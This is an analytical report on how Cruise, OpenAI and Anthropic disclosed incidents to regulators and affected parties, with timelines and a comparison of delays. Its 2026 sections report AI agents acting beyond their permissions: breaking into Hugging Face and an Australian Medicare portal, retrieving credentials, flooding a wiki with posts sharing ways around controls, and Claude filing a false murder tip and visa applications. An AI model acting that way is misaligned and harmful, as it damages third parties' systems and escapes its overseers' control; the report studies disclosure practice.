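When Cruise offered NHTSA a briefing that morning, an official replied with a list of topics that included how the car had moved "following impact". Cruise's senior director of federal affairs later argued that NHTSA could have asked about the car's movement after the collision, but the official already had. Even without that email the argument is weak, because officials can't be expected to ask about a second movement they don't know happened. During the meeting, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Attendees disagree about whether Wood or the regulator said it first, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had done this.

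The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) alleged that the footage officials saw ended at the car's first stop. CalMatters (2023) reported that Cruise insisted it had shown the complete video several times, while the Highway Patrol backed the DMV. One Cruise attendee also recalled the meeting as the DMV did, and the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video and that connection faults had probably hidden the end. It also considered the dispute irrelevant because nobody had told the DMV in words what happened after the first stop. That seems right, and a two-line email after the meeting would have left much less to dispute.

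Accounts of Cruise's call to the CPUC also conflict. The employee who made the call said he had offered the video, and internal messages from later that month support him. The analyst he called denied this under oath. A second analyst, who sent Cruise a formal request for information on 5 October, swore that nobody had volunteered the video to her either (Dilgassa (2023), in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*).

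### The missing update

At 12:40 engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement. The NHTSA and DMV meetings were over by then, and nobody called either regulator back. NHTSA received the full video at 13:40. An hour later Cruise filed the written report that federal rules require within a day of a crash. The form is supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had written the draft, and a lawyer who knew suggested changes but didn't suggest adding it.

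The error in the ten-day report came from a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and in particular about the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning her condition, but the paralegal took this to cover both questions and reported no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

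Cruise got into trouble because it treated its first account as final, with both the press and regulators, even though the known facts had changed by early the next morning. Nobody punished it for speaking early on partial information, so these failures don't support the case for checking facts before speaking.

### Suspension and penalties

The DMV learnt of the dragging from another agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for fuller footage, and on 13 October Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation that lacked the clearest camera angles. The officials insisted on the 45-second video, which Cruise uploaded that day. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV representative accused Cruise of misleading the officials, and a Highway Patrol official said the company had a duty to volunteer such facts.

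Cruise learned of the coming suspension through a political consultant on 23 October and asked for a one-day delay. The DMV emailed the order to Cruise at 10:28 the next morning, just as it announced the suspension to the public. Twenty-one minutes later, Cruise published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC, which had not received the video until 19 October, later called the post's claim misleading.

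| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Immediate suspension of permits for driverless service and driverless testing |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting and meetings |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

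The CPUC penalty was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay the higher amount. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) gives the date the settlement was approved.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. The company had reviewed its older crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury. This suggests that incomplete reporting was a habit at Cruise and not limited to the October collision.

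The three payments total about $2.1 million, but the other consequences probably hurt Cruise more. It paused driverless operations in every market, recalled 950 driving systems and cut 24% of its workforce. Its chief executive and other senior executives left, as OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported.

### Findings, allegations and a paid investigator

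Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that leaders were so focused on correcting press reports about the Nissan that they neglected everything else. No single person was responsible for making sure each authority got the same complete account. But the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

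The regulators went further. The DMV alleged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC accused the company of withholding information and making misleading public comments. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports.

Cruise and GM hired and paid the law firm, which interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not document GM's. The embarrassing findings are fairly believable because the clients had little reason to want them, but the finding on intent deserves more suspicion because it was the finding a company facing prosecution most needed.

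The evidence on whether Cruise intended to hide the dragging is mixed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the briefing, which makes a plan to hide it less likely. But employees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Ten months after the report, Cruise admitted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). The admission concerns the written report to NHTSA, and companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial, so it doesn't establish what the people in the meetings intended.

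### How much the omission explains

Most of what Cruise told regulators on 3 October was true, including that a human driver hit the woman first. The omission damaged the DMV's trust when the agency learned of it from somebody else, because it then had reason to wonder what else Cruise hadn't mentioned. One Highway Patrol official said his side felt "punked". The Cruise vice president who spoke to him wrote afterwards that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

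Still, the DMV gave a second ground for its order, that the cars themselves were unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits over the second movement even if Cruise had described it at 00:45. One case can't separate the effect of the omission from that of the safety concern. Experiments on omission and trust repair can do this better because they can vary the disclosure while holding the harm fixed. The case also can't show how often omissions go unpunished, because a company has no reason to commission a public report about an omission nobody has discovered.

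Other AI developers may not face the same penalty either. The DMV could halt Cruise's business in a morning because Cruise needed the DMV's permits. A company doesn't need a permit from California to release a language model, so it might face much milder consequences for the same silence.

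## How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in the United States in 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company held no permit that could be revoked and arguably had no legal duty to report the breach. It still told the public that its models were responsible, two days after its own first alert. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several other incidents, weeks or months after they happened. OpenAI had classified one of its incidents as a research matter instead of a security matter, and nobody outside the company was looking for a culprit. Anthropic's disclosures were late mostly because it had not noticed the incidents.

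### The Hugging Face breach

The victim of this incident, Hugging Face, knew about it before the developer did, which is unusual. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agent ran on, or whose it was. It said it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies but didn't name them.

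OpenAI had the records that could have identified the agent, but nobody there had connected them to Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date, 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and exchange messages without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, repairs the service and restarts its tests | OpenAI's security team; a software supplier hears about a vulnerability |
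| 9 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public; law enforcement already knew |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity at OpenAI | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach | OpenAI |
| 20 or 21 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
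| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds updates to its announcement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that counts from the intrusion on 11 July. The figure fairly reflects how long Hugging Face went without being told of the intrusion, but it makes OpenAI look slow to disclose the breach when the delay was mainly in noticing it. Eight of the ten days passed before the alert, and OpenAI then took a day to identify the breach and at most another to tell Hugging Face. If the hacking began on 9 July, as Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports from Hugging Face's later analysis, OpenAI took two days longer to notice.

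It is much harder to say when OpenAI told any US authority, because neither its July announcement nor its August summary mentions doing so. The only known report to the authorities came from Hugging Face and did not identify the attacker, so investigators would have lacked that information until OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

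An official who learns of an incident from a company's blog gets no named contact to call and must compete with journalists for answers. Journalists got few answers in this case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided their questions at a round table on 23 July. The next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

The 21 July announcement was still a good example of disclosing partial information. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and published them while its investigation was still open. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August it extended its account back to May. None of these additions made the first statement look dishonest, because OpenAI had told readers to expect more. In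 the first week, critics complained that the company had said too little, but not that it had spoken too soon.

The worst communication failure happened inside OpenAI. In late May, one team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. A law whose deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident has to specify whose awareness counts. If one team's knowledge is enough, OpenAI knew in late May that agents were acting without permission, but if only the responsible leaders' knowledge counts, it didn't know until some time in July.

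During the July repairs, OpenAI told a software supplier about a vulnerability its agents had used. Security teams have an established routine for reporting vulnerabilities to suppliers, but they had no comparable routine for telling anyone that an AI agent had found and used one on its own initiative, which was arguably more important to disclose.

OpenAI has since changed its internal rules so that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company accepts some false alarms in order to act quickly. It described no equivalent rule for notifying outsiders, though one would be easy to write. For example, staff could be required to call the owner of an outside system if they can't rule out within a few hours that an agent has entered it.

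### The wiki episode

Another set of OpenAI agents had been writing to the dormant German wiki since 24 May. They left about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the wiki, and the posts stopped the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) takes these dates from outside researchers, who rebuilt the deleted pages and published them on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September.

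The June visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki 76 days before the company confirmed it. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts can be true, since staff may have known well before their leaders did. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

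OpenAI explained its silence by distinguishing security incidents from research findings. The Hugging Face breach had damaged the security of two companies, so it went through a conventional incident response. The wiki posts looked to OpenAI like *misalignment*, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI had usually reported misalignment in research publications, such as the safety documents released with new models, and thought it had already described similar behaviour there.

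This has some merit, since a company can't usefully announce every odd test result. But the label also determined how quickly outsiders would hear, because a security incident set off a response plan, while a research finding could wait for the next publication.

Staff have to choose between the research and security labels early, when they know least. The unauthorised messages that one team saw in late May could also have seemed like a research curiosity, but about six weeks later agents using the same kind of message board broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later moved away from the distinction. By late September it said it had first seen the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, but had since understood that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. The wiki was also partly a security matter, because some of its posts, which anyone could read, shared ways around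 technical controls.

A better test for disclosure would be whether anyone could use the information. The wiki's moderator spent part of June deleting posts. A two-line email saying that the posts came from a test and that OpenAI was stopping it would have been useful even if the episode had no scientific interest. SiliconANGLE's account mentions no such email.

OpenAI had said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach. This was probably true, and the wiki didn't contradict it, but leaving out the wiki gave people reason to ask what else was missing, as in the Cruise case. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to request a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and to ask when it had learned that agents were using outside sites and why it hadn't disclosed this (Blumenthal, 2026). He gave the company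 until 24 September to answer.

Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had limited what outside investigators could see. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined the Hugging Face breach for the company. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had set the terms and supplied data from only one week. If so, a regulator relying on the two organisations' report would have had a sound account of that week but no way to learn about the wiki.

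By then state officials were using their legal powers to get information. The Next Web reports that fifteen states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the breach, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. These methods are slow and adversarial, and lawyers will review every answer.

### The framework OpenAI promised

On 5 September OpenAI said that within weeks it would publish rules for disclosing misalignment. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives the target times.

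| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex; may require notices to third parties or a broader safety review | None |

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face breach would have gone into the last track, for which the framework sets no deadline. It was the one incident that OpenAI disclosed within about a day of understanding it. The framework might have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode sooner. Even on the 12-day track, counting from 21 June, the public would have heard about it in early July.

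OpenAI's framework reasonably sets no deadline for the full account of a complicated case. But it also links notices to third parties with this slow track, and the cases that take longest to investigate are often the ones in which outsiders most need early notice. A short private message to the affected party doesn't have to wait for the public report. OpenAI could set a separate deadline for that message, in hours, and leave the rest of the framework unchanged.

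The framework is also about publication and gives regulators little indication of when they would be contacted about an incident. OpenAI said it was separately developing proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

The six reports are useful examples, but OpenAI warned that they show neither how often misalignment occurs nor the full range of its severity. In the earliest case, from October 2025, eleven months before publication, a model that couldn't find a source for a claim uploaded a file of its own and then tried to cite it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders published them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software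 packages.

The government was no better prepared. At a meeting in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the White House showed AI companies its framework for overseeing advanced models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document contained no process for public incident reports. Officials didn't let anyone photograph or scan it, so the companies were working largely from memory.

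### Notices to the organisations affected

On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing its models' past activity on the internet and notifying third parties as it found cases. It had notified dozens so far, including governments and universities. OpenAI said it often directs research models towards authoritative public sources, which helps explain why they ended up on official websites. MeriTalk cites press reports that the activity affected the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

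OpenAI set a fairly wide threshold for sending notices. It sends one if a model may have bypassed a security control or impaired an online service, or if misaligned behaviour had some other negative effect on a site. This last category includes what the company calls "agent spam", meaning posts that somebody else has to clean up. A wiki moderator in the same position as the one in June should now get an email.

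Sending notices case by case informs each recipient sooner than waiting for the whole review to finish, but each recipient sees only its own case. The Education Department can't tell whether the agent that reached its website also reached the Commerce Department's, so it doesn't know whether this was a stray test or part of a pattern across the government. A regulator that received copies of all the notices could tell. OpenAI hasn't published a list and generally withholds recipients' names, though recipients may identify themselves. OpenAI gave MeriTalk no further details when asked.

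This arrangement protects the affected agencies' privacy and lets them choose when to go public. Because any of several dozen organisations could announce the incident without warning, the developer needs to have its own account ready before it sends the first notice.

### Anthropic's false tip and visa applications

Two weeks later, on Friday 9 October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models, including some on federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved because some had asked it not to. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of them in a press release the same day.

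In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a public form for tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or do anything destructive, but hadn't explicitly barred it from submitting forms. In other tests, a model sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. These dates come from TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish account of Axios's reporting.

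The police and the State Department both had the false submissions on file but probably didn't know what they were. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached the unit that vets tips for detectives, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The State Department didn't process the visa applications because they were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. These routine checks kept the harm small but also made it unlikely that either agency would investigate, which left Anthropic as the only party that could work out what had happened.

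Reports give different dates for when Anthropic told the government, mainly because they refer to different recipients. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, then told the State Department on 8 October and the White House's AI task force on 9 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the police said only that they heard about it that week. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary, says Anthropic discovered the incidents on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Those two dates are consistent with the less exact news reports but need better confirmation.

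The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The full delay was nearly twelve weeks. Their complaint covers two failures, since Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip and then one or two weeks to report it. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. To notice the tip sooner, Anthropic would have needed to check what its models were submitting to other people's websites.

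Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and it had stopped the test process when it found the tip. The week's delay still mattered, because the company couldn't have known the impact from its own logs. They would show that the model had pressed "submit", but not whether a detective was now looking for the person it had invented. Anthropic could have found that out by calling the police on the first day.

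### The White House task force's reply

The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that President Trump set up to oversee AI development and safety, responded to Anthropic's disclosure within hours. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to a statement that a Federal Trade Commission spokesman posted, companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and the process was "not optional". The task force demanded that Anthropic be fully transparent with the affected parties and the public. It added that it would not tolerate late notices and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

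According to TVN24, Axios noted that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The administration had no general federal reporting duty to enforce and had so far relied on voluntary commitments. The statement is therefore better read as a political demand than as a rule, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat the two much the same.

The details the statement omits matter more to a developer trying to comply. "Immediately" could mean right after the first odd log entry or right after an investigation ends. The statement also leaves unclear whom to notify first. Anthropic told the State Department a day before it told the task force, which seems right if the aim is to let the affected agency check its own records. An official looking for a pattern across government might want the task force to be told first. A published telephone number and a one-page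 form would have helped developers report the next incident more than the warning did.

The task force still had reason to be annoyed. It heard from Anthropic on the day the company published, which left it only a few hours to establish which agencies were involved and decide what to say. A reprimand is easy to write that quickly. If Anthropic had called in late September with three lines marked as provisional, the task force could have asked other agencies to search for similar submissions before reporters began asking for comment.

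### Weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic reversed this order when they found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret, and told the US government first. According to Digg's summary, The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

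*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, said that the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause.

Telling the government first makes more sense here than it would have for the visa forms. No agent had done anything unauthorised, so this was not an incident in the usual sense, and the main danger came from publication. An attacker can use the details of a broken cipher, but the news that a model once sent the State Department an unfinished application is of little use to anyone. Officials can also use the time before publication to check which of their own systems are vulnerable.

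The case also shows why a company might hesitate to give early notice. The two companies reported a problem to the government, which asked them to stop working on the subject. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other people may find the same weaknesses. The government's request seems to have done the companies little harm so far, but other developers will have noticed it, and some may finish their research before notifying anyone.

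### Four intervals in each case

Where no notice to a public authority is known, the table gives the developer's first message to the affected party instead and marks it.

| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to first notice | First notice to someone able to act | First notice to public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8 to 10 days | Authorities: unknown. Hugging Face: 1 to 2 days | Authorities: unknown. Hugging Face: little or none, as its security team was already at work | Authorities: unknown. Hugging Face: a day at most |
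| Wiki posts | Up to 28 days, if the visits on 21 June were the first sign | Unknown; the public waited 76 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's notices to federal agencies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the press had named three agencies by late September |
| False homicide tip | About 10 weeks | About 1 to 2 weeks | Unknown | 4 days at most |
| False visa applications | About 4 to 5 months for the first; 3 to 9 weeks for the rest | About 1 to 2 weeks | Unknown | 1 day |
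| Cryptographic weaknesses | Does not apply | Unknown | Unknown | Length unknown; the government heard first |

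## How Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare portal

The Medicare case is better documented than most of the American incidents, for which nobody outside the authorities knows how long a notice took to reach an official who could act on it. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, and Information Age built a timeline from them. The internal messages made public in the Cruise case came from a company, but these let the public follow events from inside the government, which lost several days after OpenAI had already lost weeks.

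### From entry to announcement

In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reprints much of the company's apology. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found an unauthorised way into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and read internal files there.

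| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
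| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinators hear | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

The dates in press reports vary, partly because of time zones. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal. Some early reports wrongly put the entry in July, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, ends with a correction to 18 June. The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the entry to the Australian date of OpenAI's email. In Australian time, OpenAI sent the email just under 83 days after the entry.

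OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days and the government for the other 14. For at least 29 of those 83 days, OpenAI's security team had a written record and told nobody in Australia.

The 29 days mattered even though the agent had finished its work in June. From mid-August, OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a foreign government's server, but the people who could fix it were unaware of it. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so it had been open for at least the 88 days since the agent found it, and anyone else could have found it in that time.

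OpenAI also missed a much easier opportunity to tell the Australian government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September and did not raise the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian account of reporting by Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about it. If so, staff had failed to pass the news up to him for almost three weeks, as they had failed to pass information up the company between May and July, before the Hugging Face breach.

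### The government's fourteen days

The email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday in Canberra, which was 9.42am on Wednesday in San Francisco, during normal working hours. Services Australia's staff didn't see it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Checking the mailbox every 24 hours should have turned it up within a day, so either Thursday's check missed the email or the checks were more than a day apart.

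Services Australia also has a round-the-clock security operations centre, whose analysts worked on the vulnerability through the night of Monday 14 September. Staff were presumably on duty there when the email arrived, and OpenAI could have reached them if it had known whom to call. The agency had most of what a point of contact requires, but no agreement to use it for this kind of report.

On the Monday after the Friday sweep, the security team began checking whether the vulnerability was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Sharing partial information was sensible, but it stayed within that group. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until around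 19 September, four days after the team confirmed the vulnerability.

The government later criticised OpenAI for waiting, but its own staff had also waited, to a lesser extent. They had a better excuse, because the mailbox attracted hoaxes and the Prime Minister's office would soon ignore a security team that called about every tip. Still, the staff could have confirmed that the email came from OpenAI and passed it on without waiting to test the server. Confirming the sender would have been quicker, and a genuine email from OpenAI about its own agent was worth passing on whether or not the vulnerability turned out to be serious.

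In the email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence. The two sides held a briefing twelve days later, on 22 September. Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. This may be the government's most wasteful delay, because one call could have replaced days spent reconstructing the agent's actions. The technical team was testing for a vulnerability that OpenAI had already described, and OpenAI had the record of what its agent had done.

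### What OpenAI wrote, and to whom

In the five-paragraph email, OpenAI notified the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", recommended that the team responsible for the service investigate, and signed off with "Best". TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* calls the message "almost jaunty". According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write and format parts of it, but people checked and sent the final version.

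OpenAI's framing probably did more harm than its tone, though the tone made good headlines. It wrote like a researcher who had found a flaw in somebody else's server. OpenAI acknowledged that its model had read internal files and created a small test file, so a careful reader could have recognized an intrusion. But it asked the agency to look into the vulnerability, and the agency's staff did so, describing it in their first messages to colleagues as a potential vulnerability. If the first line had been "On 19 June one of our AI agents entered your Medicare statistics server without permission," staff triaging a tip line on a Friday afternoon would not have taken it for routine and might have done their work in a different order.

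OpenAI also wrote in the September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. It contradicted this less than three weeks later, in a published apology that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters to a security team more than almost anything else in the email, because an intruder can use stolen credentials to get into other systems. Security teams usually replace stolen credentials at once, but a reader of the email would have had no particular reason to hurry.

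OpenAI's "no evidence" statement was not exactly false, because it described only what the review had found so far. But the company had held the email back for four weeks to get the facts right, and it still got this one wrong. In August, it could have written "we have not finished checking for credentials; replace them to be safe."

The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the matter as a technical issue. That fits with the email coming from its security team, which followed the usual routine for reporting flaws, as OpenAI had with a software supplier in July. Such reports often go to this kind of mailbox. The routine is designed for senders who are bystanders, so it doesn't prompt them to think about ministers, police or the press.

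OpenAI had other contacts in Canberra. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails from December 2025 in which OpenAI staff wrote directly to Australian officials, including some at the Treasury, to give them a day's notice of a set of company announcements. The staff attached the draft press release, the draft blog post and a running order, and explained small changes to the text. Apparently, either the people with those contacts didn't handle the breach or nobody thought to ask them.

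### Who would speak first

Government staff had some reason to worry that OpenAI would announce the breach first. On 16 September, the day after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment, along with reports on six cases. The Prime Minister's office hadn't yet heard about the breach.

The government made the incident public before OpenAI did. After the briefing on 22 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to Altman by telephone and then told reporters in New York, where both men were attending the UN General Assembly. OpenAI issued a short statement, then a full apology on 28 September, American time. This order suggests that OpenAI left the timing to the government, which would match the policy it described in October of letting affected organisations decide whether to be named. It doesn't show whether the two sides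 agreed on a date before the telephone call or during it.

Neither side caught the other badly unprepared. The Prime Minister called OpenAI before announcing the breach on camera. The government had about five days between the news reaching the Prime Minister's office and the announcement, though only two of them came after officials felt they understood what had happened. If OpenAI had published on 16 September, most of the officials who would have had to answer questions would have learned of the breach from reporters. OpenAI could have removed this worry with no downside by saying in its first email when it planned to publish, or by promising not to publish without notice.

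### Kwon's testimony

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". According to Information Age, Kwon repeated OpenAI's earlier explanation for the delay, which was that it had wanted to understand the facts first.

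Kwon also concluded that OpenAI should use all the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear at once. This has received less attention than his conclusion that partial information is better than silence, but it may be more useful. If OpenAI had sent the same email to the same mailbox on 13 August, Services Australia would have heard four weeks sooner, but the Prime Minister's office might still have waited another nine days.

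The record of this case supports Kwon's first conclusion better than his apology does. The checking produced a five-paragraph email that left the recipients unsure what the agent had done and was wrong or out of date about the credentials. One could argue that the wait was worth it if the account had been complete and correct. In the apology, OpenAI wrote that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept Australian agencies updated (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

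Some of the delay may simply have been due to the volume of work. OpenAI was searching around 50 petabytes of records, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. The review was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors. A few people working through that many cases could easily leave one for four weeks without deciding to. If so, the company needed a short standard notice it could send before investigating each case in depth, more than it needed a change of philosophy.

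Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary notices, and "should have been probably talking to more people about how to do that well". He promised that in future the company would give notice immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened, and then provide regular updates.

In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International. This was probably the incident OpenAI added to its apology after publishing it. According to TechRadar, a model researching wildfires had extracted hidden technical details from the state parks service's fire-history site. Two days is much faster than the earlier 29, and would meet the 72-hour limit in the New York and Illinois laws. But this is only one notice, sent while the company was preparing for parliament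 to question it about lateness. A better test will be how quickly it notifies a little-known agency a year from now.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had searched its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Two days after Orr spoke, Anthropic told the US State Department about the false visa applications it had discovered in late September, a delay that made his promise look less convincing.

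### A small breach and a large reaction

As far as anyone knows, the agent took no personal data. The evidence for this comes from both OpenAI's review and Australian officials. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the officials said the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

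Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and objected, among other things, that the company had taken far too long to give notice and had done so in an unacceptable manner. Australian officials were angry about how they had heard even though the harm was slight, which makes it more likely that late or careless notice damages trust by itself. The Cruise case is weaker evidence for this because the physical harm was severe, so it is hard to separate officials' anger at the company's silence from their alarm about its cars.

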